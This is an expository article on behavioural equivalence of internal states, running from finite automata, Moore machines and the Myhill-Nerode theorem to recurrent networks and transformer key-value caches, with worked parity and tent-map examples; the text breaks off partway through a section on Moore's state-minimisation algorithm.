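# Behavioural equivalence of neural network states: same outputs for every future input

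## Sequence models, internal states and finite automata

Two internal states of a machine that reads its input one symbol at a time are behaviourally equivalent if the machine would give the same outputs from either state for every future input. The idea comes from automata theory, the mathematics of simple abstract computers, where merging equivalent states gives the smallest machine for a task. It also applies to neural networks that process sequences, since they too have internal states, often many more than their task needs. Anyone trying to work out what such a network computes has to decide which differences between its states matter.

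Neural networks and automata share some of their early history. *Finite Automata and Their Decision Problems*, Rabin and Scott's 1959 account of the theory, lists the "nerve-nets" of McCulloch and Pitts among the first published forms of the finite automaton. *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging* (Merrill and Tsilivis, 2022) traces part of the formal theory of automata to 1956 work by Kleene and Minsky on discrete models of neural networks.

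Rabin and Scott also explain that they use internal states because they wanted to study what a machine can do, however its wires, tubes and relays are arranged. Their description keeps only the machine's internal state, meaning the condition it is in just before it reads each symbol. A real machine might have billions of states, but their theory requires only that the number be finite.

### Strings, prefixes and suffixes

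An alphabet, usually written $\Sigma$, is a finite, non-empty set of symbols. In most of the examples here, it is $\{0,1\}$. For a language model, it is the vocabulary of tokens, which are the words and word fragments that the model takes as input. A string is a finite sequence of symbols, and $|w|$ is the length of the string $w$. $\Sigma^*$ is the set of all strings over $\Sigma$, including the empty string $\varepsilon$, which has length 0. Concatenating two strings means writing one after the other, so "cat" and "nap" become "catnap" (an example from the University of Illinois lecture notes *Introducing Finite Automata*). Concatenating a string with $\varepsilon$ leaves it unchanged.

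Lecture notes from the University of Calgary define $u$ as a prefix of $v$ and $w$ as a suffix of $v$ if $v = uw$. For example, "abc" is a prefix of "abcdef" and "def" is a suffix. For a machine partway through its input, it is more convenient to use "prefix" for what the machine has already read and "suffix" for the finite, possibly empty string it reads next. The string 1001 can be cut into a prefix and a suffix in five places, counting the two ends, and a machine that reads 1001 passes through one internal state at each cut. Rabin and Scott point out that a run always has exactly one more state than the input has symbols.

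A language, in this technical sense, is any set of strings. Deciding whether a given string belongs to a language can be hard. *Strings, Languages, DFAs* (Har-Peled and Parthasarathy, 2008) gives the example of all strings of decimal digits that represent a prime number. The running example here is much easier. It is the language of strings of 0s and 1s with an odd number of 1s, and the task of recognising it is called parity.

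### A recurrent network as two maps

A recurrent neural network (RNN) processes a sequence by updating a list of numbers, its hidden vector, each time a symbol arrives. The details vary with the architecture, but van Rossem and Saxe (2025), in *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, reduce all of them to two equations:

$$h_t = f_h(h_{t-1}, x_t), \qquad y_t = f_y(h_t).$$

Here $x_t$ is the symbol at step $t$, $h_t$ is the hidden vector after that symbol, and $y_t$ is the output. The recurrent map $f_h$ computes $h_t$ from $h_{t-1}$ and $x_t$. The output map $f_y$ computes $y_t$, which an observer sees, from $h_t$. Before any input, the hidden vector is a fixed $h_0$. Training adjusts the weights, the numerical parameters that determine the two maps, and both maps stay fixed after training.

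In the simplest design, which Elman introduced in 1990, $f_h$ multiplies the old vector and the input by weight matrices, adds the results and applies a nonlinear function to each entry. Later designs, such as the Long Short-Term Memory network (LSTM), use a more elaborate $f_h$. An LSTM also carries a second vector, its memory cell, from step to step. "Internal state" here means everything the network carries forward from the input read so far that can affect later outputs, so for an LSTM $h_t$ stands for both vectors.

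It helps to have a notation for reading a whole string. Write $\hat f_h(h, w)$ for the state that the network reaches when it starts in state $h$ and reads $w$ symbol by symbol:

$$\hat f_h(h, \varepsilon) = h, \qquad \hat f_h(h, wa) = f_h\big(\hat f_h(h, w), a\big),$$

where $a$ is a single symbol. Let $h(u) = \hat f_h(h_0, u)$ be the state after the prefix $u$. Then for every prefix $u$ and suffix $w$,

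$$h(uw) = \hat f_h\big(h(u), w\big).$$

Rabin and Scott wrote down the same identity for automata. The rest of the subject depends on this simple identity, because it implies that once the network has read $u$, the prefix can influence later outputs only through $h(u)$. Two prefixes that lead to the same vector therefore give the same outputs for every later input, however different they are as strings.

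Most current language models are transformers, which are harder to describe as finite automata. A transformer stores vectors for each token it has read, so its internal state grows with the input instead of staying one vector of fixed size. Van Rossem and Saxe remark that the automaton interpretation applies less clearly here, since their account of how a finite automaton forms relies on the recurrent map. The definition of internal state still makes sense for a transformer, however, and we can still ask whether two states produce the same outputs for every future input.

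### Finite automata and Moore machines

A deterministic finite automaton (DFA) has the same moving parts as the recurrent network, with a finite set in place of the space of vectors. Formally it is a tuple $(Q, \Sigma, \delta, q_0, F)$:

- $Q$ is a finite set of states and $\Sigma$ is the input alphabet;
- $\delta : Q \times \Sigma \to Q$ is the transition function, which gives the next state for each state and symbol;
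- $q_0 \in Q$ is the initial state;
- $F \subseteq Q$ is the set of accepting states.

The automaton starts in $q_0$ and applies $\delta$ once for each symbol in the string. It accepts the string if it ends in a state in $F$ and rejects it otherwise. In Har-Peled and Parthasarathy's drawings, "deterministic" means that every state has exactly one outgoing arrow for each symbol, so the current state and symbol always determine a single next state.

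A finite automaton differs from a recurrent network mainly in having finitely many states. If its state fits into $t$ bits, it has at most $2^t$ states, whatever the length of the input, so on long inputs it cannot store everything it has read and must map some prefixes to the same state. In theory, a recurrent network need not do this, because its state is a vector of real numbers, which can take infinitely many values. Otherwise the two correspond closely, with $\delta$ in the role of $f_h$ and membership in $F$ in the role of $f_y$. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) calls hidden states "completely analogous" to automaton states.

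A DFA has only two outputs, accept and reject, and many tasks need more. A Moore machine replaces the set $F$ with an output function $\lambda : Q \to O$, where $O$ is a finite set of output symbols. A DFA is the special case with two outputs, although Moore machines came first. Rabin and Scott, who knew Moore's version, dropped the output function for simplicity. A Moore machine's output depends only on its current state, just as $y_t$ depends only on $h_t$. *On the Relationship Between RNN Hidden State Vectors and Semantic Ground Truth* (2023) can therefore compare Moore machines with recurrent networks that sort their inputs into several classes.

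Har-Peled and Parthasarathy draw a DFA that accepts a string when its length is divisible by 3. Its three states form a ring, and each symbol moves it to the next state. The DFA accepts in one state and rejects in the other two, while a Moore machine with the same three states could output the remainder when the length is divided by 3, which is 0, 1 or 2.

### Parity by hand

The parity automaton needs only two states. In $q_0$ the number of 1s so far is even, and in $q_1$ it is odd. Reading a 0 leaves the state alone and reading a 1 switches it, so

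$$\delta(q_0,0)=q_0,\quad \delta(q_0,1)=q_1,\quad \delta(q_1,0)=q_1,\quad \delta(q_1,1)=q_0,$$

with $F = \{q_1\}$. It is a standard first example; Minea (2019), in *Deterministic Finite Automata*, introduces it right after an on-off switch, another machine with one bit of memory. That one bit is enough for a string of any length.

A recurrent network can do the same job with two neurons. Call their values $a_t$ and $b_t$, so that $h_t = (a_t, b_t)$, and start from $h_0 = (0,0)$. Let the maps be

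$$a_t = \max(0,\; a_{t-1} + b_{t-1} - x_t), \qquad b_t = \max(0,\; x_t - a_{t-1} - b_{t-1}), \qquad y_t = a_t + b_t.$$

The function $\max(0,\cdot)$ is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), a common nonlinearity. At most one of the two neurons is positive at any step, and their sum is $|y_{t-1} - x_t|$. When the previous output and the new symbol are each 0 or 1, the sum is 1 if they differ and 0 if they agree, so it equals the new parity. The table shows both machines processing the string 1001.

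| Symbol read | Automaton state | Network state $h_t$ | Output $y_t$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (none yet) | $q_0$ | (0, 0) | 0 |
| 1 | $q_1$ | (0, 1) | 1 |
| 0 | $q_1$ | (1, 0) | 1 |
| 0 | $q_1$ | (1, 0) | 1 |
| 1 | $q_0$ | (0, 0) | 0 |

Both machines end on "even", so the automaton rejects and the network outputs 0. Before that, the automaton stays in $q_1$ for three rows, while the network moves from $(0,1)$ to $(1,0)$ on reading the first 0. The recurrent map and the output map use only the sum of the two neurons, which is 1 for both vectors, so the network gives the same outputs from either vector, whatever input follows.

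### Which differences an interpreter can ignore

Weights can also differ without affecting the outputs. Swapping the two neurons, together with their connections, changes the network's state after reading a 1 from $(0,1)$ to $(1,0)$, but every output stays the same. Van Rossem and Saxe give this redundancy as one reason why the parameters are a complete but poor description of a network, since the order of the neurons does not affect the algorithm. A layer of 100 neurons, the size they used for parity, has more than $10^{157}$ orderings. The hidden vectors are more informative, but they too can be arranged very differently in different architectures trained on the same task.

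Someone who wants to know what procedure a trained network follows would prefer a description without these accidents. An automaton is a natural candidate. To extract one, Van Rossem and Saxe start with $h_0$ as the initial state, feed in each possible symbol and record each resulting vector as a state with an arrow leading to it. They repeat this from every new state and label each state with the network's output there. If every prefix leads to a different vector, the result is an infinite tree. For binary strings of length up to ten, it already has 2,047 states and amounts to a list of inputs with their outputs. Arrows must lead back to existing states for the diagram to become a finite procedure that works on strings of any length. For the two-neuron network, the process stops after finding three vectors, which gives one state more than parity requires.

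The extracted machine depends on the rule for when two vectors count as one state. Identical vectors are safe to merge, since the same maps act on them from then on. But the numbers in a trained network seldom match exactly, so in practice van Rossem and Saxe merge vectors that lie within a small distance of each other. Distance is a reasonable stand-in when the threshold is tiny, but as a general criterion it can fail badly, even with two neurons. The vectors $(0,1)$ and $(1,0)$ never lead to different outputs but are $\sqrt{2}$ apart, while $(0,0)$ and $(0,1)$, one for even and one for odd, are only 1 apart. A threshold loose enough to merge the first pair would also merge the second, and the extracted machine would no longer separate odd from even.

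Another approach starts from a known automaton. In *Representing Formal Languages*, Michalenko, Shah and colleagues (2019) trained recurrent networks on regular languages, the languages that some DFA recognises, and looked for a simple function that decodes the network's state into a state of the smallest DFA for the language. They found one, but it decoded to "superstates", each a cluster of several DFA states. *On the Relationship Between RNN Hidden State Vectors and Semantic Ground Truth* treats the matching as a classification problem, with the hidden vector as the input and the automaton state as the label. Both methods need the right automaton in advance. Nobody has such an automaton for a network trained on ordinary text, and even on a small formal task the network may have learned one with more states than the textbook version.

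It is also not obvious that two internal states should count as the same whenever their current outputs agree. The automaton that counts by threes rejects in two of its three states, so an observer who sees only "accept" or "reject" cannot tell those two apart when the input stops. Whether they are one state or two depends on how we define equivalence.

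## When two internal states count as equivalent

Automata theory compares two states by their present output and by every output that could still follow. The two rejecting states of the automaton that counts by threes have the same present output, but one more symbol takes one of them to an accepting state and the other to a rejecting state.

Let $h$ and $h'$ be two internal states of a network with recurrent map $f_h$ and output map $f_y$. They are behaviourally equivalent, written $h \sim h'$, if

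$$f_y\big(\hat f_h(h,w)\big) = f_y\big(\hat f_h(h',w)\big) \quad \text{for every } w \in \Sigma^*.$$

Two states $h$ and $h'$ are equivalent if, for every suffix $w$, the network gives the same output after reading $w$ from $h$ as it does after reading $w$ from $h'$. A suffix that leads to different outputs is a distinguishing suffix, and one is enough to show that the states are not equivalent. The definition compares only the output at the end of each suffix, but this also covers the outputs along the way, because each of them is the final output of a shorter suffix.

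The definition includes the empty suffix in order to compare the present outputs. Some machines produce an output on each transition instead of in each state, so the empty suffix gives no output to compare. *Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks*, a 1990s technical report by Tino, Horne and colleagues, uses machines of that type and defines equivalence over non-empty words only. In a Moore machine, leaving out the empty suffix would wrongly equate two states that show different outputs now but move to the same state on every symbol.

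### Two short proofs

For each state $h$, let $B_h$ be the function that maps a suffix $w$ to the resulting output, so $B_h(w) = f_y(\hat f_h(h,w))$. Then $h \sim h'$ means that $B_h$ and $B_{h'}$ are the same function. Equality of functions is reflexive, symmetric and transitive, so $\sim$ is an equivalence relation and divides the states into classes that do not overlap. Closeness is not transitive, because each vector in a chain can lie within 0.1 of the next while the last lies far from the first.

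The relation is also a congruence, meaning that equivalent states stay equivalent after both read the same symbol. Suppose $h \sim h'$ and let $a$ be any symbol. Reading $w$ from the state $f_h(h,a)$ amounts to reading $aw$ from $h$, so for every suffix $w$

$$B_{f_h(h,a)}(w) = B_h(aw) = B_{h'}(aw) = B_{f_h(h',a)}(w).$$

The middle step holds because $aw$ is also a suffix, and $h$ and $h'$ agree on all suffixes. Hence $f_h(h,a) \sim f_h(h',a)$. The network's next class therefore depends only on its present class and the next symbol, so we can merge equivalent states into one.

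When we know the two maps, we can prove that two states are equivalent without checking infinitely many suffixes one by one. It is enough to find a relation $R$ that holds between them, such that any two states related by $R$ have the same present output and remain related after reading the same symbol. By induction on the length of the suffix, the two states remain related after every suffix, so their outputs always agree. Computer scientists call such an $R$ a bisimulation. The earlier argument that $(0,1) \sim (1,0)$ in the two-neuron parity network used "has the same sum $a+b$" as $R$.

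### Identical vectors and nearby vectors

Identical vectors, as noted above, are always equivalent. The converse is false, and it can fail on a large scale.

Consider a network whose state is a pair $(p,t)$, where $p$ is the parity of the bits read so far and $t$ is the number of bits read. On reading $x$ it moves to $(p \oplus x,\, t+1)$, where $\oplus$ is addition modulo 2, and its output is $p$. The strings 11, 1111 and 111111 lead to $(0,2)$, $(0,4)$ and $(0,6)$. No state vector repeats as the network reads a string, because $t$ increases with every bit. But neither the output nor the update of $p$ depends on $t$, so having the same $p$ is a bisimulation. States with the same $p$ are therefore equivalent, and the empty suffix distinguishes states with $p=0$ from those with $p=1$. The network has infinitely many reachable vectors but only two equivalence classes. Someone who extracted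 an automaton by merging only identical vectors would find 21 states on strings of up to ten bits, and two more each time the maximum length increased by one.

Distance is as poor a guide to equivalence here as in the two-neuron network. The states $(0,0)$ and $(0,1000)$ are equivalent although they are 1,000 apart, while $(0,5)$ and $(1,5)$ are only 1 apart and already give different outputs. This comparison may be unfair, since a step counter is a strange way to measure distance, and vectors a millionth apart might still be safe to merge.

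They need not be. Take a network whose state is a single number $h$ between 0 and 1 and which, whatever symbol it reads, replaces $h$ by

$$T(h) = 2\min(h,\,1-h).$$

This is the tent map, named for its graph, which rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. An ordinary recurrent network can compute it with two ReLU units, since $T(h) = 2\max(0,h) - 4\max(0,h-\tfrac12)$ on this interval. Let the output be 1 when $h \ge \tfrac12$ and 0 otherwise. If the state starts at $h=0$, it stays there and the output is always 0. If it starts at $h = 2^{-k}$, it doubles at each step until it reaches $\tfrac12$ after $k-1$ steps, when the output first becomes 1. With $k=21$, the two starting states are less than one two-millionth apart. They give the same output after every suffix of up to 19 symbols and different outputs after 20.

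No two different states of this network are equivalent. As long as the outputs from two states agree, both states lie on the same side of $\tfrac12$, where the tent map doubles the distance between them at each step. Two points on the same side can be at most $\tfrac12$ apart, so the outputs must eventually differ. There are therefore as many classes as there are numbers between 0 and 1, and merging states that lie within any threshold distance, however small, joins states that behave differently.

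Tino and colleagues observe that, in their networks, the states that produce a given output on a given symbol form an open set, so all states close enough to one of them produce the same output. Because the recurrent map is continuous, the same holds for any fixed input word, but the region of states that agree can shrink as the word gets longer. In the tent network, the states that agree with 0 on all suffixes of up to $n$ symbols are those below $2^{-(n+1)}$, so only 0 itself agrees with 0 on every suffix.

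This matters for the early methods of extracting automata from recurrent networks, which clustered the hidden space into regions and treated each region as a state. These methods assume that the network behaves like a finite-state machine, and Kolen warned in the 1990s that this assumption is dangerous. For the tent network, clustering would produce a finite diagram even though the network has no finite set of states.

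### Matching present outputs

Equivalent states must have the same present output, since the empty suffix is one of the suffixes, but states with the same present output are not always equivalent. For example, a six-state counter could keep the number of 1s modulo 6, ignore 0s, and accept in states 0 and 3. Its states 1 and 2 both reject, but they are not equivalent, because reading a 1 leads from state 1 to state 2, which rejects, and from state 2 to state 3, which accepts.

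| State | Output now | Output after 1 | Output after 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | accept | reject | reject |
| 1 | reject | reject | accept |
| 2 | reject | accept | reject |
| 3 | accept | reject | reject |
| 4 | reject | reject | accept |
| 5 | reject | accept | reject |

States 1 and 2 both reject now, but the suffix 1 distinguishes them. No suffix distinguishes states 1 and 4, which also both reject now. Whether the counter accepts depends only on the remainder when its state is divided by 3, and two states with equal remainders still have equal remainders after the same input.

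Some definitions compare only present outputs. *A Semantic Framework for Neuro-symbolic Computation* (Odense and d'Avila Garcez, 2022) aims to define when a neural network encodes a set of logical statements, and it counts two network states as the same when their visible neurons have the same values. In one of its examples, three neurons form a ring and each passes its value to the next, so $(x_1,x_2,x_3)$ becomes $(x_3,x_1,x_2)$. If only $x_1$ is visible, $(0,0,0)$ and $(0,0,1)$ count as the same state. One step later, $x_1$ is 0 in the first case and 1 in the second, so the relation is not a congruence and the two states are not behaviourally equivalent.

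The framework has a second setting, the number of steps per update. With three steps per update, the ring always returns to its starting state, so the hidden values are never visible when the output is read, and two states are behaviourally equivalent exactly when their visible neurons match. Reading the output at every step distinguishes all eight states of the ring, but reading it at every third step sorts them into only two classes.

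### What the relation depends on

The ring is one example of how equivalence depends on the observer. Two people can disagree about whether two states are equivalent without either being wrong.

The most obvious choice is which outputs to record. If the step-counting network displayed $t$ as well as $p$, each of its states would form a separate class. A coarser record can merge classes but not split them. Tino and colleagues deliberately use a coarser record. Their output neurons produce numbers strictly between 0 and 1, and the researchers read a number within some tolerance of 0 as 0, a number within the same tolerance of 1 as 1, and anything else as "don't know". With a tolerance of 0.1, if two states lead to outputs of 0.03 and 0.05 after the same word, both outputs are read as 0 even though the raw values differ.

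The same issue arises in language models, where the network computes a score for every token in its vocabulary but a reader sees only the token that the software picks. Liu, Soatto and colleagues (2024), in *Meanings and Feelings of Large Language Models*, point out that infinitely many score vectors lead to the same token. States that are equivalent for the reader may therefore be easy to distinguish for a researcher who can see the scores. The researcher then has to decide whether nearly equal probabilities should count as equal.

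Allowing fewer suffixes makes more states equivalent. If only $\varepsilon$ is allowed, states are equivalent whenever their present outputs match. A restriction may be reasonable, for instance if a network will only read well-formed computer programs. But the proof that $\sim$ is a congruence relies on a closure property: if $w$ is allowed after reading $a$, then $aw$ was allowed before it. Without this property, equivalent states can stop being equivalent after reading the same symbol, so merging them can produce wrong outputs. For example, if only $\varepsilon$ is allowed, states 1 and 2 of the six-state counter are equivalent, but their outputs differ after both read a 1.

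A language model that generates text is a special case, because it reads its own output. Liu and colleagues analyse this setting. If the choice of token is deterministic, each state has exactly one continuation. Suppose the six-state counter ran this way, with 1 for accept and 0 for reject. In state 1 it would output 0, read that 0, stay in state 1 and output 0 again, forever. In state 2 it would also stay where it is and output only 0s. An observer could not tell the two states apart from the output, although feeding in a single 1 would distinguish them. Identical generated text is therefore weaker evidence that two states are equivalent than agreement on suffixes an experimenter chose freely.

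The definition also depends on whether we compare the network's actual outputs or the correct ones. I suspect this choice causes the most confusion in practice.

A task is a function $g$ that assigns the right output to every string. Two prefixes $u$ and $v$ are equivalent for the task if $g(uw) = g(vw)$ for every suffix $w$. This is the Myhill-Nerode relation, which depends only on the task. The states $h(u)$ and $h(v)$ that the network reaches after reading $u$ and $v$ are equivalent for the network if its outputs after $uw$ and $vw$ agree for every $w$. The two relations coincide when the network is right on every string, but if it is wrong on some strings, either relation can hold without the other.

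A small change to the step-counting network produces both failures. The modified network outputs $p$ while $t \le 10$ and 0 afterwards, so it solves parity only for strings of up to ten symbols. The prefixes $\varepsilon$ and 11 are equivalent for the task, since both contain an even number of 1s. If a 1 and eight 0s follow either prefix, the correct answer is 1, but the network outputs 1 after $\varepsilon$, where the whole string has nine symbols, and 0 after 11, where it has eleven. Conversely, all prefixes longer than ten symbols are equivalent for this network, but for the task, those with an odd number of 1s are not equivalent to those with an even number.

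Van Rossem and Saxe use the task version to explain how hidden vectors merge during training. In their model, two vectors can merge only if the target outputs agree after every continuation in the training data. This condition concerns the correct answers, so it can hold long before the network produces them.

### The state of a transformer

To apply this to a language model, we need to know what its state is. Each layer of a transformer computes a key vector and a value vector for every token position. When a new token arrives, the layer compares it with the stored keys and uses the results to weight an average of the stored values. In a decoder-only transformer, the usual design for generating text, no position can use later ones, so the keys and values of earlier tokens stay fixed as the text grows. Software keeps them in a key-value cache to avoid recomputing them.

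The model carries this cache forward. *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) proves that the keys and values of all layers and heads (the parallel attention units within a layer) are an exact internal state, meaning that the next cache depends only on the present cache and the incoming token.

*Bottlenecked Transformers* (2025) describes reading a token as producing both an updated cache and a vector $o_t$, which comes from the last layer at the current position. The model computes a score for every possible next token from $o_t$ and converts the scores into probabilities. It does not use $o_t$ again once the next token arrives. The cache is therefore enough to determine the outputs for every non-empty suffix, but for the empty suffix, which corresponds to the present prediction, we also need $o_t$.

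Interpretability researchers often study a single residual-stream vector, which is generally not a state. The residual stream is the running vector at one token position, to which each layer adds its result, and $o_t$ is its final value. Before the first layer, the vector depends only on the current token and its position, so it is the same for any two prefixes of equal length that end in the same token. After the last layer, it determines the present output, but the model's response to the next token also depends on the keys and values of all the earlier positions. For example, two stories might differ only in the heroine's name, mentioned long before a closing passage about the weather. The final vectors could be the same in both, but the suffix "Her name was" could still lead to different predictions because the cache holds information about the name.

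Different caches can be equivalent. A transformer whose output weights are all zero gives every token the same probability at every step, so all its caches are equivalent, even though its cache is still an exact state. Exactness alone therefore does not justify the word "minimal" in the description accompanying the 2026 proof, which calls the cache a "minimal sufficient statistic" of the input.

In *Transformers are Multi-State RNNs*, Oren, Hassid and colleagues (2024) describe a decoder-only transformer as a recurrent network with a hidden state of unlimited size. They also cap that size by dropping tokens from the cache based on how much attention each token receives. On four long-range tasks, the results were nearly on par with the full model, in some cases with an eighth of the cache. Much of the cache evidently made little difference to those tasks. Equivalence requires more than this,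 because a token that was useless for those tasks could still be needed to answer a question they didn't include.

The growing cache also rules out the shortcuts of checking whether two states are identical or close together. Two prefixes of different lengths have caches of different sizes, so the caches are never identical, and there is no obvious way to measure the distance between them. A transformer resembles the step-counting network in this respect.

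### From Moore's experiments to recurrent networks

The definition goes back to Edward Moore's 1956 paper *Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines*. Moore asked what an experimenter could find out about a machine's state by feeding it symbols and watching its outputs, without looking inside. Two states are indistinguishable if the experimenter could not tell them apart with any sequence of inputs. Anil Nerode's *Linear Automaton Transformations* followed in 1958, and the relation now named after him compares input histories instead of states. Two histories are equivalent if the same later inputs always lead to the same later outputs.

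An advantage of Nerode's version is that it doesn't assume any states at the start. Rojas and Wachel (2022), in *On state-space representations of general discrete-time dynamical systems*, start from a map from input sequences to output sequences and require only that it is deterministic, does not depend on future inputs and behaves the same at all times. They take the Nerode classes of histories as the states and prove that the next class depends only on the present class and the input. This is the congruence argument again, for inputs from any set. They connect this construction with Rudolf Kalman's idea of a state in control theory, the smallest set of values that, together with later inputs, is enough to predict the system's behaviour.

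Control theorists usually want to recover the state from the outputs, so equivalent states are a problem for them. They call a system observable if, for any two different states, some input sequence leads to different outputs. In an observable system, two states are behaviourally equivalent only if they are the same state. The tent network is observable, but the step-counting network is not.

Albertini and Sontag (1992), in *State Observability in Recurrent Neural Networks*, worked out when this holds for networks of the form

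$$x^+ = \sigma(Ax + Bu), \qquad y = Cx,$$

where $x$ is the state, $x^+$ the next state, $u$ the input, and $\sigma$ a nonlinear function applied to each neuron. Two things can hide a difference between states. There may be a direction in the state space that both $A$ and $C$ send to zero, so that the output misses it and the update erases it. Or there may be a group of neurons that the output does not read and that influence only one another. If either exists, the network is not observable. The two-neuron parity network has the first defect. In this notation

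$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ -1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad C = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix},$$

and both matrices send $(1,-1)$, the difference between $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, to zero. The step counter is a simple case of the second, a component that affects only itself and that nothing reads.

For a certain class of networks, Albertini and Sontag proved that these two defects are the only ways distinct states can be equivalent, so equivalence can be checked with linear algebra instead of by testing infinitely many input sequences. The inputs must range over all real numbers, each neuron needs its own input weights, and shifted and rescaled copies of $\sigma$ must be linearly independent. The logistic sigmoid, the standard nonlinearity at the time, meets the last condition, but ReLU does not, because $\max(0,2u) = 2\max(0,u)$. The result can fail without that condition. Albertini and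 Sontag give a two-neuron network with $\sigma(x) = x^2$ that has neither defect but still outputs 0 forever from every state of the form $(\alpha, 4\alpha)$, whatever the input. Albertini and Dai Pra, in *Recurrent neural networks coupled with linear systems*, later treated networks with a linear part and gave an algorithm that computes all pairs of indistinguishable states.

Liu, Soatto and colleagues (2025) applied the question to language models in *Observability of Latent States in Generative AI Models*. They conclude that current transformer models are observable, but that several state trajectories can fit the same visible text if the model has a system prompt the user cannot see. They define the state as the window of recent tokens, which the observer can ordinarily see, so once the model has generated enough text to fill the window, the visible text is the state. The result therefore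 concerns whether a reader can reconstruct the state from a transcript, and leaves open whether two different, fully visible prompts would lead to the same outputs after every suffix.

Tino and colleagues assumed a recurrent network that exactly mimics a known finite-state machine in which every state is reachable and no two states are equivalent. The network has uncountably many states, many of them equivalent. Their definition of equivalence also applies to states of two different machines, so for each state $q$ of the finite machine they considered the set of all network states equivalent to $q$. Every state in that set carries the same information about the input so far. Grouping the network's reachable states into these sets gave them a finite machine identical to the original except for the names of its states.

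The apparent conflict between this result and Albertini and Sontag's theorem that a typical sigmoid network has no two equivalent states comes partly from slightly different architectures, but more from different ways of observing the network. Albertini and Sontag allow any real number as input and read the outputs exactly, while Tino and colleagues use input symbols from a finite alphabet and round the outputs to symbols. Tino and colleagues' result also requires the network to be right on every input word, however long, which is a strong assumption for a network trained on finitely many examples.

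## From equivalent states to the smallest automaton

Tino and colleagues recovered a finite machine from their network because they had assumed that the network mimicked one. Many tasks cannot be done by any finite machine. John Myhill and Anil Nerode proved in the late 1950s that a finite machine exists for a task exactly when the task's prefixes fall into finitely many equivalence classes.

Two prefixes $u$ and $v$ are Myhill-Nerode equivalent for a language $L$, written $u \equiv_L v$, when no suffix distinguishes them with respect to $L$. By the Myhill-Nerode theorem, $L$ is regular exactly when $\equiv_L$ has finitely many classes. The smallest DFA that recognises $L$ then has one state per class, and it is unique apart from the names of its states. Parity has two classes, for even and odd numbers of 1s. The language of strings whose length is divisible by 3 has three, one for each remainder.

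### Proof of the theorem

Suppose a DFA with $n$ states recognises $L$. Two prefixes that lead to the same state get the same answer after every suffix, so they are equivalent. Prefixes from different classes therefore lead to different states, so there are at most $n$ classes.

For the converse, suppose that $\equiv_L$ has finitely many classes, and write $[u]$ for the class that contains $u$. Build an automaton from the classes themselves:

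- the states are the classes;
- the initial state is $[\varepsilon]$;
- the transition function is $\delta([u], a) = [ua]$;
- the state $[u]$ accepts if $u \in L$.

The last two lines use one member $u$ of each class, so we have to check that the choice of $u$ makes no difference. If $u \equiv_L v$, the empty suffix shows that $u$ and $v$ are both in $L$ or both outside it, so the choice doesn't affect acceptance. It doesn't affect transitions either, because $u \equiv_L v$ implies $ua \equiv_L va$ (the congruence property), by the same argument as for states. Without this property, a merged state could need two different arrows for one symbol. For example, merging states 1 and 2 of the six-state counter would require two different arrows for the symbol 1.

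The automaton is in state $[u]$ after it reads $u$. This holds for $\varepsilon$, and if it holds for $u$, it also holds for $ua$, because reading $a$ takes the automaton from $[u]$ to $[ua]$. It therefore accepts exactly the strings in $L$, so $L$ is regular. It has one state per class, and no DFA for $L$ can have fewer, because prefixes from different classes must lead to different states.

Any other DFA for $L$ with equally few states is the same as the one we have just built, except for the names of its states. Each class must have its own state and no state is left over, so we can name every state after the class of prefixes that lead to it. The initial state is then $[\varepsilon]$, and the symbol $a$ leads from $[u]$ to $[ua]$, as in the automaton above.

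MacIver, in *The Myhill–Nerode theorem and the Minimal Deterministic Automaton*, considers the theorem less useful than the machinery of its proof, but for neural networks the number of classes is useful too. The argument that different classes need different states doesn't assume a finite set of states, so it also applies to a recurrent network. A network that is right on every string must reach at least as many different hidden vectors as the task has classes, and it may reach many more, as the step-counting network does. The proof also works for tasks with more than two outputs if we replace membership in $L$ with the correct output $g(u)$ and the DFA with a Moore machine.

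### A language with infinitely many classes

Consider the language of strings that consist of $n$ copies of $a$ followed by $n$ copies of $b$, for any $n$:

$$L = \{a^n b^n : n \ge 0\}.$$

If $i < j$, appending $b^j$ to $a^j$ gives a string in $L$, but appending it to $a^i$ gives a string with too many $b$s. So $b^j$ distinguishes the two prefixes, and $\varepsilon, a, aa, aaa, \dots$ all belong to different classes. By the theorem, no DFA recognises $L$. For example, a DFA with 100 states would reach the same state after two of the 101 prefixes from $\varepsilon$ to $a^{100}$, and would then give a wrong answer on one of them after a suitable number of $b$s.

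Building an automaton from the classes still works for this language, but the result has infinitely many states. If we cut the language off at $n = N$, it becomes regular and has $2N+2$ classes, so the smallest automaton grows linearly with $N$. There are $N+1$ classes for the possible runs of $a$s, $N$ for the number of $b$s still needed once the $b$s have begun, and one for strings that no continuation can bring into the language.

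### Merging the states of a known automaton

Often we start with an automaton that may be larger than necessary, and we can apply behavioural equivalence directly to its states. *Minimization of Automata* (Berstel, Boasson and colleagues, 2010) defines the quotient automaton, whose states are the equivalence classes $[q]$ of the old states. Its initial state is $[q_0]$, its transitions are $\delta([q],a) = [\delta(q,a)]$, and a class accepts if its members do. Again, the congruence property ensures that the transitions do not depend on which member of a class we pick.

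If every state of the old automaton is reachable, the quotient is the minimal DFA, because two prefixes are equivalent exactly when the states they lead to are equivalent. Any unreachable states have to be removed before merging. For example, if the parity automaton had a third state that accepted every suffix but that no input reached, that state would not be equivalent to either of the others. Merging would therefore leave it in place, although it has no effect on the language.

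The next step is to find which states are equivalent. Repeatedly merging states that have the same output and the same next state for every symbol is safe, but it can miss equivalent pairs. In the six-state counter, states 0 and 3 both accept, but on reading a 1 they go to states 1 and 4, which have not been merged yet. The other two equivalent pairs have the same problem, so no states can be merged. Berstel and colleagues give a smaller example with two accepting states that lead to each other.

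### Splitting classes instead

Edward Moore's method works in the opposite direction. It starts by treating all states with the same output as equivalent, then separates two states only if some sequence of inputs produces different outputs from them. Computer scientists call this partition refinement.

Two states are $k$-equivalent, written $p \sim_k q$, if they give the same output after every suffix of length at most $k$. So $\sim_0$ compares only present outputs, and $\sim$ is the relation we want. Bassino, David and Nicaud (2009), in *On the Average Complexity of Moore's State Minimization Algorithm*, list the two facts that make the method work. One is a rule for getting from $k$ to $k+1$:

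$$p \sim_{k+1} q \iff p \sim_k q \ \text{ and } \ \delta(p,a) \sim_k \delta(q,a) \text{ for every } a \in \Sigma.$$

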